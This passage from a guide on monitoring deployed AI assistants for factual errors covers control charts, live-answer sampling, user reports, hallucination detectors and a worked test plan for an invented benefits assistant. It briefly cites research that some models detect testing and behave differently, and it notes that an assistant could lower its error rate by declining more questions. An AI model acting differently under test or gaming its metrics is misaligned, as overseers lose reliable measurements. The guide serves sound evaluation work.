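new total = old total + this week's errors − 20

If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero, and here they investigate when it reaches 10. Suppose three weeks bring 23, 25 and 22 errors. The total goes from 3 to 8 to 10, so the CUSUM signals in the third week, though no single week reached 28. The table compares the average number of weeks before each chart signals.

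| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (false alarms) | about 290 | about 380 |
| 5% | 21 | 11 |
| 6% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 8% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The CUSUM detects small rises sooner than the control chart without giving more false alarms, and both detect large rises equally quickly. The control chart is easier to explain to a manager. Testers can run both on the same results, but they will get slightly more false alarms than with either alone.

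Both charts depend on knowing the usual error rate. If it is really 4.5% and the testers have set it at 4%, the control chart will give a false alarm about every 15 months instead of every five and a half years. The rate measured in a single week of 400 questions can easily be off by half a percentage point or more, so testers should average at least ten weeks before they set the limits. They should also check whether the weekly results vary more than the formula predicts. If some weeks' questions are harder than others, for example because a new law is in the news, the limits need to be wider.

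### Limits for reused questions

Writing 400 fresh questions a week, each with a checked reference answer, is a lot of work, so many teams will reuse the same ones. The 6.9% limit is then too high, because reuse removes the variation between questions and leaves only the variation in answers to the same question.

Suppose that, of 400 reused questions, the assistant always gets 10 wrong, gets each of another 12 wrong half the time, and always gets the other 378 right. It makes 16 errors a week on average, the usual 4%. Only the 12 questions vary, so the standard deviation is √(12 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1.7 errors, compared with 3.9 for fresh questions. The upper limit drops from 6.9% to 5.3%. A week with 22 errors would be a clear signal on the reused set, while fresh questions would produce 22 or more errors by chance about one week in 12.

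Because testers can't know in advance which questions are unstable, they can run the whole set at least ten times before starting the chart and use the spread of the results to set its limits.

A reused set is therefore very good at detecting changes, but it covers only its own questions, and leaks and tuning will gradually make its results look too favourable. The tenant-advice team could run 100 reused questions every day to catch sudden changes, and 400 fresh ones every week to estimate the error rate. When either chart signals a change, the team should first regrade stored answers, which takes minutes and needs no new questions. If the old answers now get worse marks, the team needs to fix the grader before changing the assistant.

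## Checking live answers and correcting errors

Even weekly tests with fresh questions miss some errors that users get. Testers ask each question in a clean session, while a real user may ask it ten messages into a conversation about something else. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) also points out that some models can detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently.

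A fault can also affect too few answers for a test to show it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, so a test of 400 questions would have included about three such requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline. The bugs lowered quality in general, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false statements they caused. A fault that caused only factual errors would be just as hard to catch, so testers also need to check answers that users actually received.

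### Sampling live answers

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 100,000 answers a week, and a program sorts them by topic into low-risk and high-risk groups. Checkers then take a random sample from each group, spread over the whole week.

| | Answers | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Answers that each checked one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 95,000 | 475 | 10 | 2.1% | 200 |
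| High-risk | 5,000 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 10 |

The raw error rate is 35 ÷ 975, or 3.6%, which is too high because of the extra high-risk answers in the sample. As with the strata of a question set, testers correct this by weighting. Here they multiply each wrong answer by the number of answers it represents:

(10 × 200 + 25 × 10) ÷ 100,000 = 2,250 ÷ 100,000 = 2.25%

The weighted rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from the low-risk group. For high-risk answers alone, the interval is 3.4% to 7.3%.

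Checkers often need to see some of the conversation to understand a question. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of an assistant on WhatsApp, found that about 22% of typed queries needed more context. In 63% of those cases the previous question and answer supplied that context, and in nearly all the rest the earlier conversation contained nothing relevant. Showing checkers only the previous question and answer is therefore usually enough, and it exposes less of the user's private life than showing the full conversation.

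The team should remove personal data before checkers see anything. Software can find names and account numbers, but Rao and colleagues cite research in which such detectors missed most sensitive content in sexually explicit conversations. They also warn that timestamps and details of someone's activities can identify a person. For example, a tenant who mentions that her landlord is also her employer and that she has just found out she is pregnant may be recognisable without a name. A person should therefore check the text after the software has cleaned it. Replacing details is better than deleting them, because the city and the month a tenancy ended may determine which rule applies.

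Privacy rules can also slow an investigation. Anthropic's privacy controls made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce because they limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly ones that users hadn't reported. A plan should set out in advance who may read which conversations, and users should be told. If users can opt out of review, the sample represents only those who didn't.

Checkers also need a deadline, such as one working day for high-risk answers and a week for the rest. If they find a wrong date within a day, the team may still have time to warn the tenant who received it. After a month, the official page may have changed, leaving the checker unable to tell what it said originally. Answers that nobody can settle in time should stay in the results, marked as undecided, because they are often the difficult ones.

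### What user reports can show

Most wrong answers probably never lead to a report. The WaLLM researchers rated the answers to a random tenth of the typed queries from the service's first three months. About 9% were unacceptable, meaning inaccurate or giving outdated information too vaguely for the user to notice. They then looked for signs that users doubted the answers, such as a correction, a rephrased question or a request for another answer, and found none for nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable ones. That result comes from only about 30 answers, and a few heavy users sent most of the queries. Some users may also have noticed the error and given up.

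Users show doubt about an answer much more often than they formally report an error. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. In about 36,000 exchanges, the developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of the answers. They could often see whether the code worked, so people asking about law or medicine may well report even fewer of the errors they get. Ratings also measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, since a user can dislike a correct answer or like a subtly wrong one.

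People notice errors mainly on subjects they already know, which is a serious limitation because they often consult an assistant about things they don't know. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. One participant looked for odd phrasing, which wouldn't help with a fluent error.

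The number of user reports can't give an error rate, because users notice some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose the tenant-advice assistant gives 10,000 answers about office opening hours, 1% of them wrong, and 10,000 about legal deadlines, 5% of them wrong. Users notice half of the wrong opening hours and 2% of the wrong deadlines, and report one in ten of the errors they notice. They would then report about five wrong opening hours and one wrong deadline, although the assistant gave 100 wrong opening hours and 500 wrong deadlines.

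| Topic | Wrong answers | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Legal deadlines | 500 | 10 | 1 |

Users send five times as many reports about opening hours as about deadlines, even though the assistant makes five times as many errors about deadlines. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as ambiguous. Reports may rise because the assistant is making more errors, because a newspaper has written about it, or because the feedback button has moved.

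User reports are still very good at revealing particular faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the company's coding tool worse in March and April 2026. Neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems at first, and Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

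Operators can find more possible errors by reading users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues had a model classify the tone of these messages from developers and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of exchanges, more than 13 times as many as had a rating. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. This method finds only errors that users noticed, and it also picks up complaints about correct answers. Operators can add confirmed errors to a test like OpenAI's, which replays flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on that test.

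### Automatic warning signals

Software can also flag suspicious answers that no user has questioned. One common signal is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, calculates it as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a small language model decides.
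3. Work out each group's share p of the total, weighting each answer by how probable the model considered it, or simply counting answers if those probabilities aren't available.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p.

If ten answers all mean "14 days", the entropy is 0. If six mean 14 days, three mean 30 days and one means 10 days, it is 0.90. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30.

Researchers usually report how well such a signal works as an AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these results for semantic entropy on three small models:

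| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The signal was weakest on medical questions for all three models, and medicine is a field where operators would especially want it to work. *BEACON* (2026) tested semantic entropy on its own set of questions and found an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.82 in the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other signals. High scores can also mislead, because the right and wrong answers in a test set may just be worded differently. *PARALLAX* (2026) therefore treats a detector's score as suspect if a simple comparison of the wording does almost as well.

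A signal's detection rate depends on how high a score must be before the software flags an answer, so the AUROC alone doesn't determine it. A signal with an AUROC of about 0.78 might catch 60% of wrong answers while also flagging 20% of right ones. Applied to the 100,000 weekly answers, it would flag 1,350 of the 2,250 wrong answers and 19,550 right ones. Only 6.5% of the flagged answers would be wrong, but checking them would still find almost three times as many errors per check as random sampling. The signal is therefore useful for deciding what to check next, but it can't replace the random sample because it would miss 900 wrong answers.

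Many of the errors that semantic entropy misses will be ones the model makes consistently, because the method is better at catching guesses. If the assistant has learned an old deadline, or keeps retrieving an old leaflet, it will give the same wrong answer ten times and the entropy will be zero.

An unsupported citation is a more useful signal for an assistant that answers from documents. The software runs a grounding check, which tests whether each cited page supports the answer. This can catch an invented source or a misread page, but not an error that comes from an outdated leaflet. There seems to be little published evidence on how many live errors such a check catches, so a team should measure its own detection rate by swapping the citations in some correct answers for pages that don't support them and counting how many the software flags.

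### From a report to a fix

Participants in NIST's workshops complained that it is often unclear what to do after monitoring finds a problem, according to Rao and colleagues. A test plan should specify the response before launch. Suppose a tenant reports that the assistant gave ten days as the deadline for landlords to return a deposit when the tenant accepts the deductions. That was the deadline in the invented law until 2026, but it is now 14 days.

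1. Confirm the error. A checker compares the stored answer with the law in force on the day the assistant gave it, then asks the question again several times. If the assistant now answers correctly, the original answer still counts as an error.
2. Judge the severity. A wrong legal deadline is a major error, so the team switches off answers about deadlines straight away and links to the official guidance instead. It also searches the logs for other tenants who got the same answer and warns them if it can.
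3. Find the cause, by replaying the question and changing one thing at a time.
4. Fix the cause. Here the team removes an old leaflet from the assistant's documents.
5. Add new variants of the question to the regression set, such as one in the second language and one from a landlord's point of view. The team keeps some of them away from the developers.
6. Retest related questions, including other rules that changed in 2026 and other pages from the same publisher. A few questions about unchanged rules will show whether the fix has broken anything.
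7. Restore the feature if it passes. If it doesn't, the team keeps it switched off or goes back to an earlier version.

The table shows how replaying the question can identify the cause.

| Change | Likely cause if the answer becomes correct |
|---|---|
| Supply the current law with the question | The retrieved source |
| Remove the instructions one line at a time | An instruction, such as a length limit that cuts out exceptions |
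| Use another model with the same source and instructions | The model |

If the stored answer matches the law but not the reference answer, the reference answer is wrong. The team then corrects it and regrades any earlier results that used it.

Anthropic found one of its 2026 faults by removing lines from its coding tool's instructions one by one and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that a new line, which limited final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, had caused a 3% drop. Weeks of testing before release had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

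A team can roll back a change without knowing what caused the error. In 2025, Anthropic rolled back suspect code on Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the bug there. Rolling back only helps if the earlier version was right. Going back to last year's assistant wouldn't correct the deposit deadline, because that version would also give ten days. The team has to withdraw the feature until it has fixed the source.

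The plan should also state the limits that trigger these steps. For the tenant-advice assistant, one confirmed major error on a legal deadline could close that topic, while a signal on a control chart would only start an investigation. If the whole 95% interval for the weighted rate of major errors is above the pass mark, the operator should withdraw the assistant.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners, but it soon gave them advice that was illegal to follow. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it and published their findings in March 2024. According to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*, the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers and told business owners they could take some of their workers' tips.

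The city left the chatbot online. The Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams defended this decision while admitting that the answers were "wrong in some areas". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes how readers who asked the chatbot about work and housing after the story came out got more bad advice. A later audit by the New York City Comptroller's office (2026) also found that the chatbot gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

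In January 2026, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, decided to shut down the city's AI chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) quotes him putting its cost at around half a million dollars, and VICE describes the decision as part of an effort to save money.

The journalists chose their own questions, so their tests couldn't measure an error rate, but the city didn't need one to act. One confirmed answer telling employers to take tips was reason enough to switch off wage advice that day and link to the official rules, while leaving the rest of the service running. Instead, 22 months passed between the first reports and the decision to close the service.

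## A complete test plan, written out

With a written plan, a team decides who can switch an assistant off, and on what evidence, before anyone has a reason to argue about it. The plan below is for Benefits Guide, an invented assistant that uses a GPT-style model and official documents to answer the public's questions about welfare benefits. The benefits, rules, working times and test results are also invented.

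### Scope and error classes

| Entry | What the plan specifies |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain housing support, disability payment and carer's payment to the public, in the country's main language and its largest second language |
| Excluded uses | Working out what one person will get, predicting the decision on a claim, advising on an appeal already under way, tax, immigration |
| Model | The provider's dated version of August 18, 2026, at medium reasoning effort and the default temperature |
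| Instructions | Version 12: answer only from the retrieved pages, link to them, ask for any missing detail that changes the answer, decline excluded topics |
| Tools and sources | A search tool covering 410 official pages, copied on September 7, 2026; no web search |

The plan separates mistakes that could cost someone money from other mistakes. One costly mistake is telling people they don't qualify when they do, because they may never claim. Another is telling people they don't need to report a change when they must, because they may have to pay money back.

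| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly error | A false statement that could lose someone money or leave them in debt | "You can't get carer's payment if you earn £170 a week." (The limit is £180.) |
| Other major error | Wrong on the point the person asked about, but with no money at risk | "The helpline is open on Saturdays." (It's closed.) |
| Minor error | False, but the answer to the question is still right | Uses the department's old name |
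| Costly omission | Leaves out a required fact, which could cost someone money | Tells a claimant to report that a relative has moved in, but not that they have only 21 days |

Costly omissions aren't factual errors, so the testers report them separately. These omissions still count towards the limit on costly mistakes, because the claimant loses the same money either way.

### Questions and reference answers

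The testers draw the questions at random from six months of helpline enquiries, after removing personal details.

| Stratum | Share of enquiries | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Applying, documents and contacts, main language | 50% | 300 |
| Eligibility and amounts, main language | 25% | 300 |
| Deadlines, appeals and changes to report, main language | 15% | 300 |
| All topics, second language | 10% | 300 |

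The testers report results separately for three smaller sets of questions. Developers can use the 250 tuning questions as they like, but they never see the 1,200 release questions. Another 100 questions are out of scope. For the last 50, the testers remove the page that contains the answer and check whether the assistant makes up an answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, automates this kind of test, according to IMDA. It writes questions from an organisation's documents and then removes the information one piece at a time.

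Each release question has a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | My brother moved in last week and I get housing support. Do I have to tell anyone? |
| Required claims | Yes; within 21 days of the move |
| Also acceptable | "Three weeks" |
| Wrong | "21 working days"; "at your next review" |
| Source | Housing Support Act, section 14; official page on changes to report |
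| Checked | September 9, 2026 |
| Expires | When the Act or the page changes |

One benefits adviser writes the record, and another answers the question without seeing the record. If an official page contradicts the law, the reference answer follows the law, and the adviser tells whoever maintains the page. Benefit rates change every April 1, so every reference answer that contains an amount expires on that date.

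### Grading and pass marks

A benefits adviser reads all 1,200 answers and marks major errors and missing required claims. A grading model checks the same answers claim by claim against the official pages and the reference answers. Each works without access to the other's verdicts. A senior adviser settles every disagreement and rechecks a sample of the answers that both passed. Reading an answer takes about five minutes, far less than writing a question, so there is little reason to base a release decision on the model alone. The team uses the model mainly in the daily tests, and the release test shows how far they can trust it there.

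The assistant may decline a question without it counting as an error, but it must then link to the right page or the helpline. Asking for a detail that changes the answer counts as an attempt to answer. Error rates are shares of all the questions in a stratum, including those the assistant declined. Because the assistant could lower its error rate by declining more questions, the plan also sets a minimum share it must answer.

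| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Answers with a major error, weighted by share of enquiries | Upper end of the 95% interval below 3% |
| Answers with a costly error or omission | At most 3 of the 300 in every stratum |
| Questions answered | At least 85% in every stratum |
| Out-of-scope questions declined | At least 90 of 100 |
| Nothing invented when the page is missing | At least 48 of 50 |

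The limit on costly mistakes is strict enough that an assistant with a true rate of 3% in a stratum has only a 2% chance of passing there. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% in all four strata would fail at least one of them about a quarter of the time. The team accepts this because it can repair and retest the assistant, whereas a claimant who misses a deadline may never get the money.

### Repeat tests, decisions and records

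| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every day | The model grades answers to 100 fixed questions |
| Every week | Advisers check 50 live answers, half of them on topics where mistakes cost money |
| Every month | Testers ask 100 fresh questions |
| Before April 1 | Testers ask about every rate and limit that is about to change |
| After any change to the instructions, search tool or documents | Testers run a regression set of 300 questions in both languages |
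| Before a new model version, benefit or language | Testers run the full release test with new questions |
| After a confirmed costly error | The duty adviser switches off the topic until the team has fixed and retested it |
| After a control-chart signal | The test lead starts an investigation that day |

The head of the benefits service decides whether to release. Either the test lead or the senior adviser can stop a release, and neither reports to the development team. The head may change the overall pass mark, but must give a written reason and keep the original mark on record. Nobody may loosen the limit on costly mistakes after seeing the results.

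For every test, including failed attempts, the team keeps the questions, answers, retrieved pages and verdicts. It also records the versions of the model, instructions, code and documents, along with all settings. A label on each record shows whether it came from debugging, tuning or the final test.

### One release

The testers ran the release test in September 2026. Each row covers 300 questions.

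| Stratum | Answered | Answers with a major error | Costly errors | Costly omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying, main language | 97% | 3 (1.0%) | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Eligibility and amounts, main language | 94% | 5 (1.7%) | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Deadlines and changes, main language | 91% | 5 (1.7%) | 2 | 1 | Pass |
| All topics, second language | 89% | 16 (5.3%) | 7 | 2 | Fail |

The weighted rate of major errors was 1.7%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 2.9%, so the assistant met the overall target. It also declined to answer 94 of the 100 out-of-scope questions and invented nothing in 49 of the 50 missing-page tests.

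In the second language, however, nine answers contained costly mistakes, three times the limit. An overall limit would have missed this, because only a tenth of enquiries are in that language, so the weighted rate of costly mistakes was 0.6%. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since a true rate of 1% would produce nine or more such answers in fewer than one test in 200.

The plan allows a partial release if the team can reliably switch off the stratum that failed, so the team set the assistant to answer any message in the second language with the number of a helpline staffed by speakers of that language. The team tested this with 50 messages and released the rest of the service in October.

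One developer had suggested releasing everything with a banner telling users to check important answers. The plan rules out loosening this limit, and nobody had tested whether users would follow the banner's advice.

To find the cause, the testers looked at which pages the assistant had retrieved. IMDA compares an assistant that answers from documents to a student in an open-book exam, who can fail by finding the wrong chapter or by misreading the right one. Of the 18 second-language answers with a major error or a costly omission, 11 relied on out-of-date translations, including seven of the nine with costly omissions. In four, the assistant misread the right page, and in three it confused two benefits with similar names.

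The same fault can occur even when the answer is right, so the testers also checked the retrieved pages for 50 correct main-language answers about amounts. In three cases the search had missed the right page and the model had evidently answered from memory. Those answers would probably have become wrong on April 1, when the rates changed.

The team removed the translated pages and had the assistant search the main-language pages, then reply in the second language. The old questions had guided the repair, so the testers wrote 300 new ones. This time six answers had major errors and two had costly mistakes, and the regression set showed no new failures. The second-language service opened in late November, and the published report included the failed attempt. The plan allows one retest per release, so an assistant with a true rate of 3% has about a 4% chance of passing at least one of the two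 attempts.

The release test also checked the graders. After the senior adviser had settled the disagreements, 29 answers had major errors. The first adviser had found 25 of them, the model had found 26, and both had found 22. The number they both missed can be estimated with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the adviser and the model missed errors independently, the estimated total would be 25 × 26 ÷ 22, or about 29.5, so both would have missed less than one. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for a person to spot may be hard for the model too.

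### Hours and what to cut first

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Scope, error classes, pass marks and roles | 40 |
| Writing 1,200 questions and reference answers, 20 minutes each | 400 |
| Answering them blind, 10 minutes each | 200 |
| Writing the 400 other questions, 10 minutes each | 67 |
| Reading 1,200 answers, 5 minutes each | 100 |
| Settling disagreements and rechecking a sample | 25 |
| Repeated runs, retrieved pages, analysis and report | 50 |
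| Total | about 880 |

That is about six months of full-time work for one person, with three-quarters of the time spent on questions. The second-language retest added 175 hours. The weekly and monthly checks take roughly 95 hours a month, so a year of them takes more hours than the release test.

*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says it is an open question which steps matter most on a small budget. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. IMDA suggests testing with a suitable subset of the questions, or running the full set once and repeating only a smaller part, such as the prompts that gave borderline results.

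The Benefits Guide team should first cut the routine questions about applying from 300 to 100, which would save about 117 hours. The upper end of the interval for the overall error rate would rise from 2.9% to about 4%, so the team would have to give up the overall pass mark, but the other three strata would be as well tested as before. Next, the team should drop the second language from the launch, which saves 175 hours and is safer than launching with it half tested. The last things to cut are the blind second answer and the adviser's reading of answers on topics where mistakes cost money.

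A team with 150 hours could cover one benefit in one language, with 150 questions about money and 50 routine ones. If the assistant made no costly mistakes on the 150, the team could be 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes was below 2%. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test more than half the time. For comparison, IMDA describes how Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, used 400 samples to test an assistant that writes summaries for money-laundering investigators. Half were in English, a quarter in Mandarin, and the rest contained deliberate flaws such as missing values.

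### Where the plan follows published guidance

The plan follows the order of IMDA's Starter Kit, which has three steps. The first is to identify the risks, decide how much testing they justify and set thresholds. The second is to test the assistant's output, then its components, such as the search tool. The third is to check whether the results meet the thresholds and decide what to do next. By IMDA's criteria, Benefits Guide needs extensive testing because it is open to the public, many of its users are vulnerable, and nobody reviews an answer before a claimant reads it. The plan covers only hallucination and inaccuracy, the first of the Starter Kit's five risks. The team would need separate tests for bias, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts.

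The plan uses more questions than IMDA suggests, because it has to show that costly mistakes are rare in each stratum. An adviser also reads every answer, while IMDA recommends expert checks on a smaller sample.

In the United States, NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. In early December, the a list of announcements from NIST's AI centre included no final version. The centre's newest draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is on a different subject.

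AI 800-2 is for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. Like the Starter Kit, it has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Benefits Guide's plan follows that order but uses its own questions, because no public benchmark covers this country's benefit rules.

The international network's guidance builds on the NIST draft. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the guidance as the network's first best-practice document. The guidance covers existing automated tests but not how to build new ones or interpret the results, which are two of the hardest parts of this plan. Another NIST draft comes closer to covering how to build new tests, with a four-stage method for designing a test around one organisation's needs.

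The plan takes several practices from the network, including small trial runs, complete logs of both the model and the grader, and a comparison of the grader with human judgement. But it divides the questions differently. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of them for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it notes that the absolute size of each set matters more. That split suits evaluators who are trying to bring out a model's best performance. Benefits Guide has 1,450 questions for tuning and release combined, so the split would leave only about 73 to 109 per stratum for the final test. Even with no costly mistakes, the team couldn't show that the true rate was below about 3–4%.

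The separate roles and retesting rules resemble those in Zhou's *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (2026). Zhou sorts failures into six risks, matches each with tests, and recommends a frozen regression set that runs whenever the model, prompts, search ranking or main documents change. Experts can save time by producing several test cases in one session. This works well for a regression set but not for a release test, which needs independent questions.

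Zhou would also allow a minor prompt change after running only part of the regression set. Benefits Guide's plan requires the whole set because a small edit can do real damage, as Anthropic's one-line limit on response length did. Zhou's framework sets no metrics or thresholds, so a team that adopts it has to choose its own pass marks. Nobody has yet tested the framework across several organisations.

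### The criticism that NIST says too little about reliability

The main criticism of the NIST draft comes from the researchers at Princeton University, who argue that it concentrates on accuracy and says too little about reliability. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency: whether the system behaves the same way each time
- robustness: whether it copes with changes such as a reworded request
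- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: how bad its failures are

Being "valid and reliable" is already the basis of trustworthy AI in NIST's risk framework. The Princeton researchers want the final version of AI 800-2 to include repeated runs, reworded prompts, confidence checks and reports on the severity of errors. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly.

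The draft covers repeated trials, sensitivity to prompts and worst-case behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge, but it treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton evidence is preliminary and comes from a few benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks, so it may not apply equally to an assistant that only answers questions. Still, the criticism is largely right for a public service, where two neighbours with the same question should get the same answer.

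In Benefits Guide's release test, the testers asked 100 of the main-language questions about eligibility, amounts and deadlines five times each. Nine of the 500 answers had major errors, a rate of 1.8%. One question got an answer with a major error every time and four others got one each, so 5% of the questions had at least one. The testers had no good basis for a pass mark on consistency in a first release, so they reported the result without setting one. The team repaired the page behind the question that always failed. For the other four, it replaced the model's answers with fixed text written by an adviser.
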